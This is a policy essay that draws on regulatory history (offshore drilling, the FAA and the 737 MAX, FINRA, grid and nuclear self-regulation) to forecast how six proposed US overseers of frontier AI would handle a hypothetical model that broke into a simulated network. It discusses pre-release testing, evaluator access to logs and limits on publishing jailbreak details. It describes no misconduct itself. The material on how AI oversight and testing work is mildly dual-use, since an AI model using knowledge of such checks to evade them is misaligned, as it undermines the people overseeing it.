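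The Department of the Interior promised "no regulatory rollbacks" in *Transition to the Marine Minerals Administration*, but in August it proposed easing safety requirements for Arctic drilling. The merger may not be the cause. Anchondo (2026), in *Interior moves to ease Obama-era Arctic drilling requirements*, notes that this is the Trump administration's second attempt, and the first came while the bureaus were still separate. Separation also did not protect the safety bureau's top official in Alaska. In the fall of 2025 he warned in a public comment that staffing had fallen below sustainable levels, and the administration put him on leave after the press reported his warning.

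### Aviation

The 1958 law that created the FAA required it to promote civil aviation as well as regulate it. In May 1996 a ValuJet airliner crashed in the Florida Everglades, killing all 110 people aboard, and critics said the FAA had been too friendly to the fast-growing airline. That October Congress removed the promotional duty and made safety the agency's highest priority. The negotiators who wrote the final bill said they wanted to address a public perception that the two duties conflicted, and did not expect the FAA to change its organization or functions.

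The FAA's habits changed little. In 2003 it started a program that treated airlines as its "customers." In 2007 FAA supervisors let Southwest Airlines keep flying planes that were overdue for crack inspections. Two inspectors told Congress in 2008, and the agency dropped the word "customer" in 2009. That year, Biber still listed the FAA among the agencies with conflicting goals.

The FAA also continued to depend on manufacturers after its mandate changed. The agency had long let some of their employees check designs on its behalf. A 2005 rule let large manufacturers choose those employees themselves. About 1,500 people at Boeing came to do this work, overseen by about 45 FAA staff. By late 2016, the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the 737 MAX to Boeing.

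The MAX had new software that could push the plane's nose down based on readings from a single sensor. Boeing made the software more powerful during development, and key FAA officials did not fully understand the change. The FAA certified the plane in March 2017. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. China and the European Union grounded the plane before the United States did. A House committee later found that FAA managers had overruled their own engineers on other safety questions after Boeing objected.

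The FAA's acting head told Congress in 2019 that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the certification work it delegates to aircraft manufacturers. An AI overseer with a few dozen testers would also have too few staff to do all its safety testing itself.

The FAA's record as a regulator was mixed. After a crash near Buffalo in February 2009, American airlines went almost 16 years without another crash that killed more than one person. Many safety experts give some of the credit to cooperation, including programs that let pilots and mechanics report their own mistakes without punishment. The FAA also became stricter with Boeing without its duties moving to another agency. Congress tightened the rules on delegation in 2020. After a panel blew out of a MAX in flight in January 2024, the agency capped the plane's production at 38 a month and did not raise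 the cap until October 2025.

### Why scandals make transfers hard to judge

Moving a duty takes a lot of political effort, which officials seldom make while things seem to be going well. After a disaster, a reorganization is quick to announce and easy to defend. The Interior Department broke up the Minerals Management Service before investigators had finished studying the Deepwater Horizon spill. Carrigan found bills from the years before the spill that would have reorganized the agency, but none would have split it, and some would have given it more work. He calls the breakup largely symbolic but thinks it may have been useful for that reason, because it satisfied a demand for action without locking in a policy that the public would soon stop wanting.

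One problem with comparing enforcement before and after a move is that Congress tends to change the law, the budget and the leadership at the same time, as it did for mines.

Public attention also fades after a scandal. The New York Times and The Washington Post together ran 20 articles mentioning offshore oil or gas in March 2010 and more than 200 in May, but by August the number was approaching its usual level. By 2012 congressional hearings had also returned to their earlier pattern. A new agency may therefore be strict in its first two years only because of the attention. The old agency may have become stricter for the same reason before it lost the duty, as the Agriculture Department did with DDT, so a fair comparison has to start before the scandal.

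The third problem is luck. Suppose a disaster has a 5 percent chance of happening in any year, whichever agency is responsible. The chance of ten years without one is about 60 percent (0.95^10), so a transfer that achieved nothing would look like a success more often than not.

By these standards, the pesticide case shows the most, because the old and new agencies disagreed about the same decision. Mine safety comes second, because deaths before and after the move can be compared with the earlier trend. That comparison suggests the transfer added little to the effect of the 1969 law. The offshore case is third. Carrigan's evidence about political pressure is strong, but the split left both bureaus in one office, so it is weak evidence of what a truly separate regulator would have done. Aviation shows the least about choosing an agency, since no duty changed hands, but it does suggest that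 deleting a promotional duty from a statute achieves little if the staff, workload and dependence on industry stay the same. The 1974 nuclear split, which had modest effects, also ranks near the top.

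## What would each proposed AI overseer be likely to do?

Moving a safety duty to a different agency changed enforcement sharply for DDT but hardly at all for coal mines, so the officials who would do the work and the powers they would hold are a better guide to how a department would oversee AI than its name. American politicians, companies and campaigners have proposed six main candidates: an enlarged CAISI in the Commerce Department, the Energy Department, a self-regulatory organization (SRO), a new commission or department, a security agency, and the states.

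The hypothetical model that broke into a simulated network is a useful test case for all six proposed overseers. It succeeded in 3 of 20 attempts, a stray password may explain two of those successes, and its developer wants to release it on Monday.

### What the proposals would set up

OpenAI's blueprint, published in June 2026, would have Congress make CAISI permanent and let it hire as quickly as the government did for its chip subsidy program. Once the center had enough staff, developers would have to submit their most capable models for testing before public release. The center could recommend fixes but not block a release. After deciding whether to release the model, the developer would publish the center's findings and its own response. If the center missed its deadline, even for lack of staff, the developer could release the model without penalty.

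Two proposals in Congress would also give Commerce a leading role, according to Kalkar and colleagues. Under the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, the center would license private bodies to audit frontier developers twice a year. The FRONTIER AI Act, a bipartisan bill from July, would require a similar assessment every six months. The Institute for Security and Technology estimates that the Obernolte-Trahan draft implies about $100 million a year for the center, ten times its current appropriation.

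The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, a bill by Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would have the Energy Department test the largest AI models. Developers would have to give the department what it needed for the tests, and any developer that released a model without taking part would owe at least $1 million a day. The bill does not require models to pass the tests. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

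Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a plan for a self-regulatory organization (SRO) that would report to the SEC. According to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), the plan is meant to satisfy banks worried about cyberattacks and AI companies tired of improvised orders. As of July, officials had not decided how to fund the body, what it would test or what the SEC would do.

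Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, has proposed a similar industry-funded body with a board of independent technical experts. Developers would submit models up to 30 days before release. Nguyen and colleagues note that submission would be voluntary at first and later become a condition of selling in the United States.

Thomas also wants an SRO, but he would rather the SEC not supervise it. He thinks the SEC lacks the technical knowledge and security clearances to judge cyber and biological risks. He would move NIST's model testers elsewhere in Commerce and build a supervisor around them.

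Other proposals would create a new agency. *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, from ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, proposes an independent agency led by commissioners from both parties and possibly funded by developers' fees. It would license large training runs and large data centers, and could order a developer to shut down a dangerous model. Representative Ro Khanna has also proposed a new federal body. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligent AI, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence.

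Some officials in the Trump administration would rather have intelligence agencies evaluate models, and the NSA already sets the threshold for the voluntary review. ControlAI advises against putting the overseer in a military or intelligence agency because legal limits on how such agencies deal with Americans would hamper their work with American companies.

Among the candidates, only state regulators already have binding laws on frontier AI. Connecticut has added a pilot program in which the state approves up to five private verifiers. A company that passes their checks can use the result as evidence in a civil lawsuit.

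Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has focused on what powers an overseer should have. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the labs and a government power to block risky training. He would also make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Government would make the final decision, but the evaluators inside the labs would have the best day-to-day knowledge.

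Such a blocking power could be strong or almost never used, depending on what triggers it. Anthropic has also circulated a draft bill, described by Kalkar and colleagues, that would let the government act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk. The threshold is a biological weapon, cyberattack or loss of control that could kill 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. Three break-ins on a simulated network would probably not meet that threshold, even if the overseer were the strict Safety Inspectorate.

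### Forecasts for the six candidates

The first table sets out the traits that the evidence from other industries suggests are worth examining.

| Overseer | Mission and likely staff | Clientele and money | Exposure to the president | Proposed powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged CAISSI | Measurement; engineers, many from AI companies | About five developers; yearly federal budget | Very high | Compulsory tests, no power to block |
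| Energy Department | Weapons science and energy; national laboratory scientists | Laboratories, energy firms and AI partners; yearly federal budget | High | Compulsory tests, fines of at least $1 million a day |
| SRO under the SEC | Keeping the industry safe and trusted; well-paid engineers and examiners | Its own members; industry money | Moderate, through the SEC | Binding rules, examinations and penalties |
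| New commission or department | Whatever its founders give it; mostly new staff | Not yet formed; fees or federal budget | High | Licenses, bans and shutdown orders |
| Security agency | Intelligence and defense; analysts with clearances | Military and intelligence users; largely secret budget | High | Undefined beyond the current voluntary review |
| State regulators | Financial supervision, law enforcement and disaster response; lawyers and examiners | Banks, insurers and voters; state money | Low, unless Congress overrides state law | Published safety plans, incident reports, audits and modest fines |

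The second table lists forecasts for each overseer's first three years, assuming no major AI accident. Each percentage is a rough judgment of the chance that the forecast proves right.

| Overseer | Likely enforcement | The invented model on Monday | Confidence | What would prove the forecast wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged CAISSI | Careful testing with mild consequences | Released with a published warning | 75% | Developers postpone several major releases because of its findings |
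| Energy Department | Demanding about weapons risks, mild about others | Released after a quick look at the hacking tests | 55% | Its toughest cases have nothing to do with weapons or national security |
| SRO under the SEC | Strict about procedure, reluctant to stop a large member's release | Released with extra monitoring and a promised retest | 60% | It holds back a leading member's main model without pressure from the SEC |
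| New commission or department | Strict at first, then in line with the president | Postponed | 55% | It approves nearly everything from the start, or stays equally strict under a hostile president |
| Security agency | Strict about hacking and foreign access, with little explanation | Postponed for secret reasons | 60% | It publishes its reasons and puts as much effort into harms unrelated to security |
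| State regulators | Strict about missed reports, hesitant about technical judgments | Released, with questions afterward | 75% | Their first big case turns on whether a safety test was good enough |

Most of the confidence in the CAISI forecast comes from the statute, which gives the agency no power to block a release. It can't postpone Monday's release, whoever works there. Its warning could still embarrass the developer or help someone who later sues the developer, and a developer with cautious customers might wait. The forecast for the commission is less certain because it depends more on the commission's mission and staff.

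### The closest calls

Commerce and Energy would both promote AI while overseeing it. Energy has better scientists for some of the work. Its national laboratories design nuclear weapons and run classified computers, and its nuclear security staff have already tested Anthropic's models for weapons knowledge. But in November 2025 President Trump ordered the department to build an AI platform for science, and the department soon signed agreements with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. It also inherited the promotional half of the old Atomic Energy Commission. Its approvals of test reactors should soon show how strict it is with projects it wants to succeed.

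If a court imposed only the minimum fine in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, $1 million a day, a developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue could pay it and keep selling the model, since it takes in about $55 million a day. The ban on releasing the model would matter more, but only if the department asked a court to enforce it.

An enlarged CAISSI could also be less predictable than the table suggests. The Commerce Department's testers wouldn't be able to stop a release, but officials in its export bureau would. In June 2026, White House alarm led to the shutdown of Anthropic's two models. Enforcement might be mild for months and then suddenly severe, which would be hard on developers without doing much for safety.

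A new agency would probably attract people who want to regulate AI. The consumer finance bureau and Japan's nuclear regulator were both strict in their early years, but both were created after disasters, and a commission created in a calm year might have less support. It would also be slow to start. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission opened three months after Congress passed the law creating it because it inherited a staff, while the consumer bureau took a year. An AI commission might take longer, since the government employs so few people who can test frontier models.

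A Department of Artificial Intelligence could behave differently as the politics changed. Under Sanders and Casar's bill, its first job would be to enforce a ban, and few companies could persuade it not to. But a president who opposed the ban could decline to enforce it, since courts rarely review such decisions. If a later Congress lifted the ban, AI companies would be the department's natural clientele, much as farmers were the Agriculture Department's when it regulated pesticides.

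The forecast for the security agency is the hardest to check. The NSA has strong reasons to worry about a model that can break into networks, and it may also want to use one. It could delay a public release for both reasons, and nobody outside the agency would know which mattered more. It would also be a target for spies, because it would hold unreleased models from every leading developer. Nguyen and colleagues want a small group with clearances to pass intelligence to the testers without writing the tests. They also want rules on what the testers may publish to be set before the testers make any classified findings.

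State regulators are largely protected from the president but not from Congress. OpenAI wants a federal law to override state laws on the same risks once the federal system is in place, and the Obernolte-Trahan draft would override some state laws too. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that Congress could override the state laws years before the federal tests were ready. In the meantime, nobody would enforce either set of rules. Congress could avoid this gap by letting each state rule lapse only when its federal replacement takes effect.

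### What FINRA's record suggests about an SRO

Supporters of an SRO usually point to FINRA. Its board has 12 public governors, 10 industry governors and the chief executive, according to FINRA. If everyone votes, a decision needs 12 votes, so the industry governors need only two more. Those votes could come from two public governors who have developed conflicts of interest of their own, a worry that Nguyen and colleagues describe as "composition drift."

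The public majority on FINRA's board followed a scandal. In 1996 the SEC found that FINRA's predecessor had failed to police the Nasdaq stock market properly and that Nasdaq dealers had too much influence over the regulator. The SEC's order required strong public representation on the board. In November 2026 FINRA asked the SEC to let industry governors outnumber public ones by one or two (Bureaucracy Times, *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules*, 2026). On the smallest board the proposal allows, industry would hold 7 of 13 seats and could win any vote by itself.

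FINRA's case for the change is partly reasonable. FINRA sold Nasdaq long ago, which ended the conflict behind the 1996 order. Professional staff, not the board, decide whom to charge, and the audit committee would keep its public majority. Still, a safeguard that the SEC created can disappear with the SEC's consent. Legislators who want a public majority on an AI body should write it into the statute.

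FINRA's enforcement has been uneven. In 2021 it imposed the largest penalty in its history, fining the trading app Robinhood $57 million and ordering it to pay customers about $12.6 million. But a review committee found in 2009 that FINRA had received warnings from at least five sources between 2003 and 2005 about the financier Allen Stanford, whose fraud cost investors about $7 billion. FINRA was slow to investigate, partly because its staff doubted their authority over the products he sold. The SEC, a public agency, had also failed to act on repeated warnings about Stanford and Bernard Madoff.

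More recently, FINRA has moved toward cooperation. It merged its enforcement department into a larger group in 2025 and tried letting firms investigate some of their own lapses, according to the trade publication *FINRA modernizes oversight*, from Global Relay. In July 2026, an outside review recommended changes that could make it easier for firms to earn credit for cooperating, according to Law360's *FINRA Report Signals Quicker, Clearer Enforcement Ahead*. This approach might get problems fixed faster or weaken deterrence, and fine totals alone could not show which. FINRA restricts how it uses fine money, so it has less reason to punish firms just to fund its budget.

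The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, an industry body that sets rules for the power grid, shows what an SRO needs from the government agency behind it. After a freeze knocked out Texas power plants in 2011, the corporation chose voluntary guidance on preparing plants for cold weather. Another freeze in 2021 caused blackouts, and the state attributed 246 deaths to the storm. A mandatory cold-weather standard took effect only in 2023. The federal energy regulator can order the corporation to propose a standard but cannot write one itself. Thomas would let an AI supervisor demand a rule by a deadline and write the rule itself if the SRO's response was inadequate.

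The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which utilities founded after the Three Mile Island accident to inspect one another's plants, is a more hopeful example. The political scientist Joseph Rees argued in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) that it brought real improvements because utilities knew an accident at one plant would hurt them all. But the institute criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little result, until the federal regulator shut the plant down in 1987 after learning that operators had slept on duty. The institute's criticism then helped push out the utility's top executives.

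An AI accident could damage every developer in the same way, so a small club of developers might police its members seriously. Thomas adds that developers will want their rivals inspected. That incentive works for a flaw that only one company has, but all five might agree to ignore a weakness that every model shares.

Choosing the SEC as supervisor adds the risk that one person might end up approving all the safety rules for frontier AI. The SEC's governing statute does not require a quorum. A single commissioner could already act alone if the other seats were empty, and the SEC's *Commission Quorum Requirement*, a rule from September 2026, also lets one commissioner decide a matter when the others are disqualified. The president can now dismiss commissioners at will, and so could leave only one in office.

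*Financial Crises Teach Us* (Steele, 2026) uses the history of financial regulation to argue that self-regulatory bodies can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight. FINRA's record fits that view. It does a lot of routine inspection that the SEC could not afford, but it has been least reliable on large frauds whose legal status was unclear. The legal status of releasing a frontier model will often be unclear too.

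### Features that could make up for a weak home

Legislators may end up with an agency they would not have chosen, so it helps to know which additions would help most. One possible addition is a limit on industry funding. Nguyen and colleagues compare companies that pay their own evaluators with the bond issuers that paid credit-rating agencies before the 2008 crisis. They would let AI companies pay for shared testing tools but keep industry money away from the people who define what "safe" means.

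Thomas would fund the SRO by charging companies that sell computing power, at a rate between a minimum and a maximum set by statute. A charge of 0.1 percent on $200 billion of computing would raise $200 million, twenty times CAISSI's appropriation. This would spread the cost beyond the developers and make it harder for Congress to underfund the overseer. The charge would not be fully neutral, though, because Google and Amazon both sell computing power, and Google also builds frontier models while Amazon invests in Anthropic.

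Funding does little for an overseer if a developer can refuse it access to a model. Nguyen and colleagues would put funding and access in the same multiyear agreement so that a company could not quietly withdraw either one. The agreement would include models that the company uses only internally. Kalkar and colleagues would have evaluators write down what they need before testing begins, and would send disputes to binding arbitration. They would also let an evaluator report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so that a company could not improve its result by withholding information. In the invented case, the evaluator would ask for the full logs of all 20 attempts, and the developer could not offer a phone call instead.

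Access to internal models matters most under Amodei's plan. A review that begins at public release would miss a model that a company uses only to design its successor. A company that expects a harsh review also has more reason to keep its best model in-house.

The easiest addition could be a second body that publishes its own findings. In American aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and publishes what it finds, but has no power to regulate airlines. The transportation secretary must answer its recommendations in writing within 90 days. This did not prevent the failures over the Boeing 737 MAX, but it makes ignoring a warning more embarrassing. CAISI could do the same job if an SRO or another department made the decisions, though it would need a statute protecting its right to publish.

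Some findings should stay private because a detailed account of a jailbreak helps attackers. Kalkar and colleagues propose giving the full report to the company and the body that licenses the evaluators, then publishing a short statement of the result and its limits. The two evaluators that disagreed about a model could then discuss their disagreement publicly without explaining how to misuse the model. Some AI companies have already let outside evaluators work inside their offices, but Kalkar and colleagues report tension over what those evaluators may publish.

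### What happens when a review runs out of time

If five developers each submitted four models a year and CAISSI had enough staff for 12 thorough evaluations, it would fail to finish 8 of the 20, and under OpenAI's rule the developers could release all eight. The Institute for Security and Technology objects that such a rule would restrain developers least when the center was busiest, and suggests a limited extension instead of automatic permission. An extension would help if three developers filed in the same week, but not if the center were permanently short of staff, because the queue would grow by eight models a year.

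The default also affects what companies want from Congress. If developers can release a model when the overseer misses a deadline, they benefit from an overseer too small to finish its work. If they must wait, they lose sales whenever the overseer is slow, so they have a reason to support a larger budget. Drug companies had to wait for FDA approval when they agreed to pay fees in 1992, although the agency's rushed approvals show the danger of deadlines.

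If a rule stops every unreviewed model, a president with a grudge could block a company by having the overseer do nothing. OpenAI's rule avoids putting one government censor between a company and its customers. The Institute for Security and Technology accepts that aim as legitimate but criticizes the result.

A better default might depend on what the testers have found by the deadline. The developer could release the model if no early test had crossed a warning line. Otherwise, the model could go to a limited group of customers for another 30 days while testing continued. The invented model's 15 percent is above its developer's 10 percent line, so it would go to the limited group, and the engineers would have time to remove the password and repeat the test. Under this rule, a lenient official would have to act to release a doubtful model, and an official who wanted to block it for longer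 would have to give reasons.

### The case against a strict overseer

The threshold for joining the system would mostly determine how much strict rules protect the largest AI companies from new rivals. Thomas points out that the established members of an SRO would have a reason to set the threshold to their own advantage, so he would let the supervisor set it. He suggests covering companies whose models took at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, a level that only a handful of models on the market reach. ControlAI would require a license for training runs above 10²⁵ operations, a tenth as many, which would bring in more companies.

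Any threshold would also become outdated. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, expected the cost of a given AI capability to fall about tenfold in a year. At that rate, a capability that costs $1 billion to build in 2027 would cost about $10 million in 2029, and a rule aimed at the largest companies would apply to startups. Review delays would also hurt startups more. A startup with a year's cash would spend a quarter of it during a three-month review, while a large company could keep selling its older models.

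Ball thinks a single government regulator would adapt too slowly. He favors a voluntary version of regulatory markets, in which developers that met the standards of an authorized private body would gain protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse. Oversight would cover a whole company, including its internal practices, rather than one model. He includes safeguards to keep the private bodies from competing by lowering their standards. But fear of lawsuits may not persuade many developers to join, since harm from AI is often hard to trace to one model.

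Strict rules are more likely to drive development abroad under some proposals than under others. A rule about releasing models in the United States applies wherever the developer works, so a company could not avoid it by moving its laboratory. Training rules are easier to escape because a company could train in a data center in another country. That is a problem for the licenses ControlAI wants and for Amodei's proposed power to block risky training, unless other governments adopt similar rules or the United States controls where advanced chips go.

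Companies can also keep products out of a market with strict rules. In 2024 Meta withheld some of its new models from the European Union, citing unpredictable regulation. European users lost access and were little safer if attackers elsewhere could still use the same models.

Competition with China makes this argument more urgent in Washington. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, a model that rivaled more expensive American ones. Claims Journal reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, blamed America for "tying itself in knots," partly over government approval of models. The timing doesn't support him very well, because the June restrictions on Anthropic lasted less than three weeks and Moonshot must have started work on its model well before June. But a standing review that delayed every American model by several months could give foreign developers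 a real advantage, especially if customers could freely download the foreign models.

Thomas would hold foreign models used by American businesses to the same safety requirements as American models. Cloud companies could not offer a closed foreign model until the SRO had certified it. Businesses using models that anyone can download would have to pay for testing, although the government could pay to test popular ones. He admits that a determined individual could get around these rules. They would still cover most business use, so American developers would lose fewer customers to rivals that skipped the tests.
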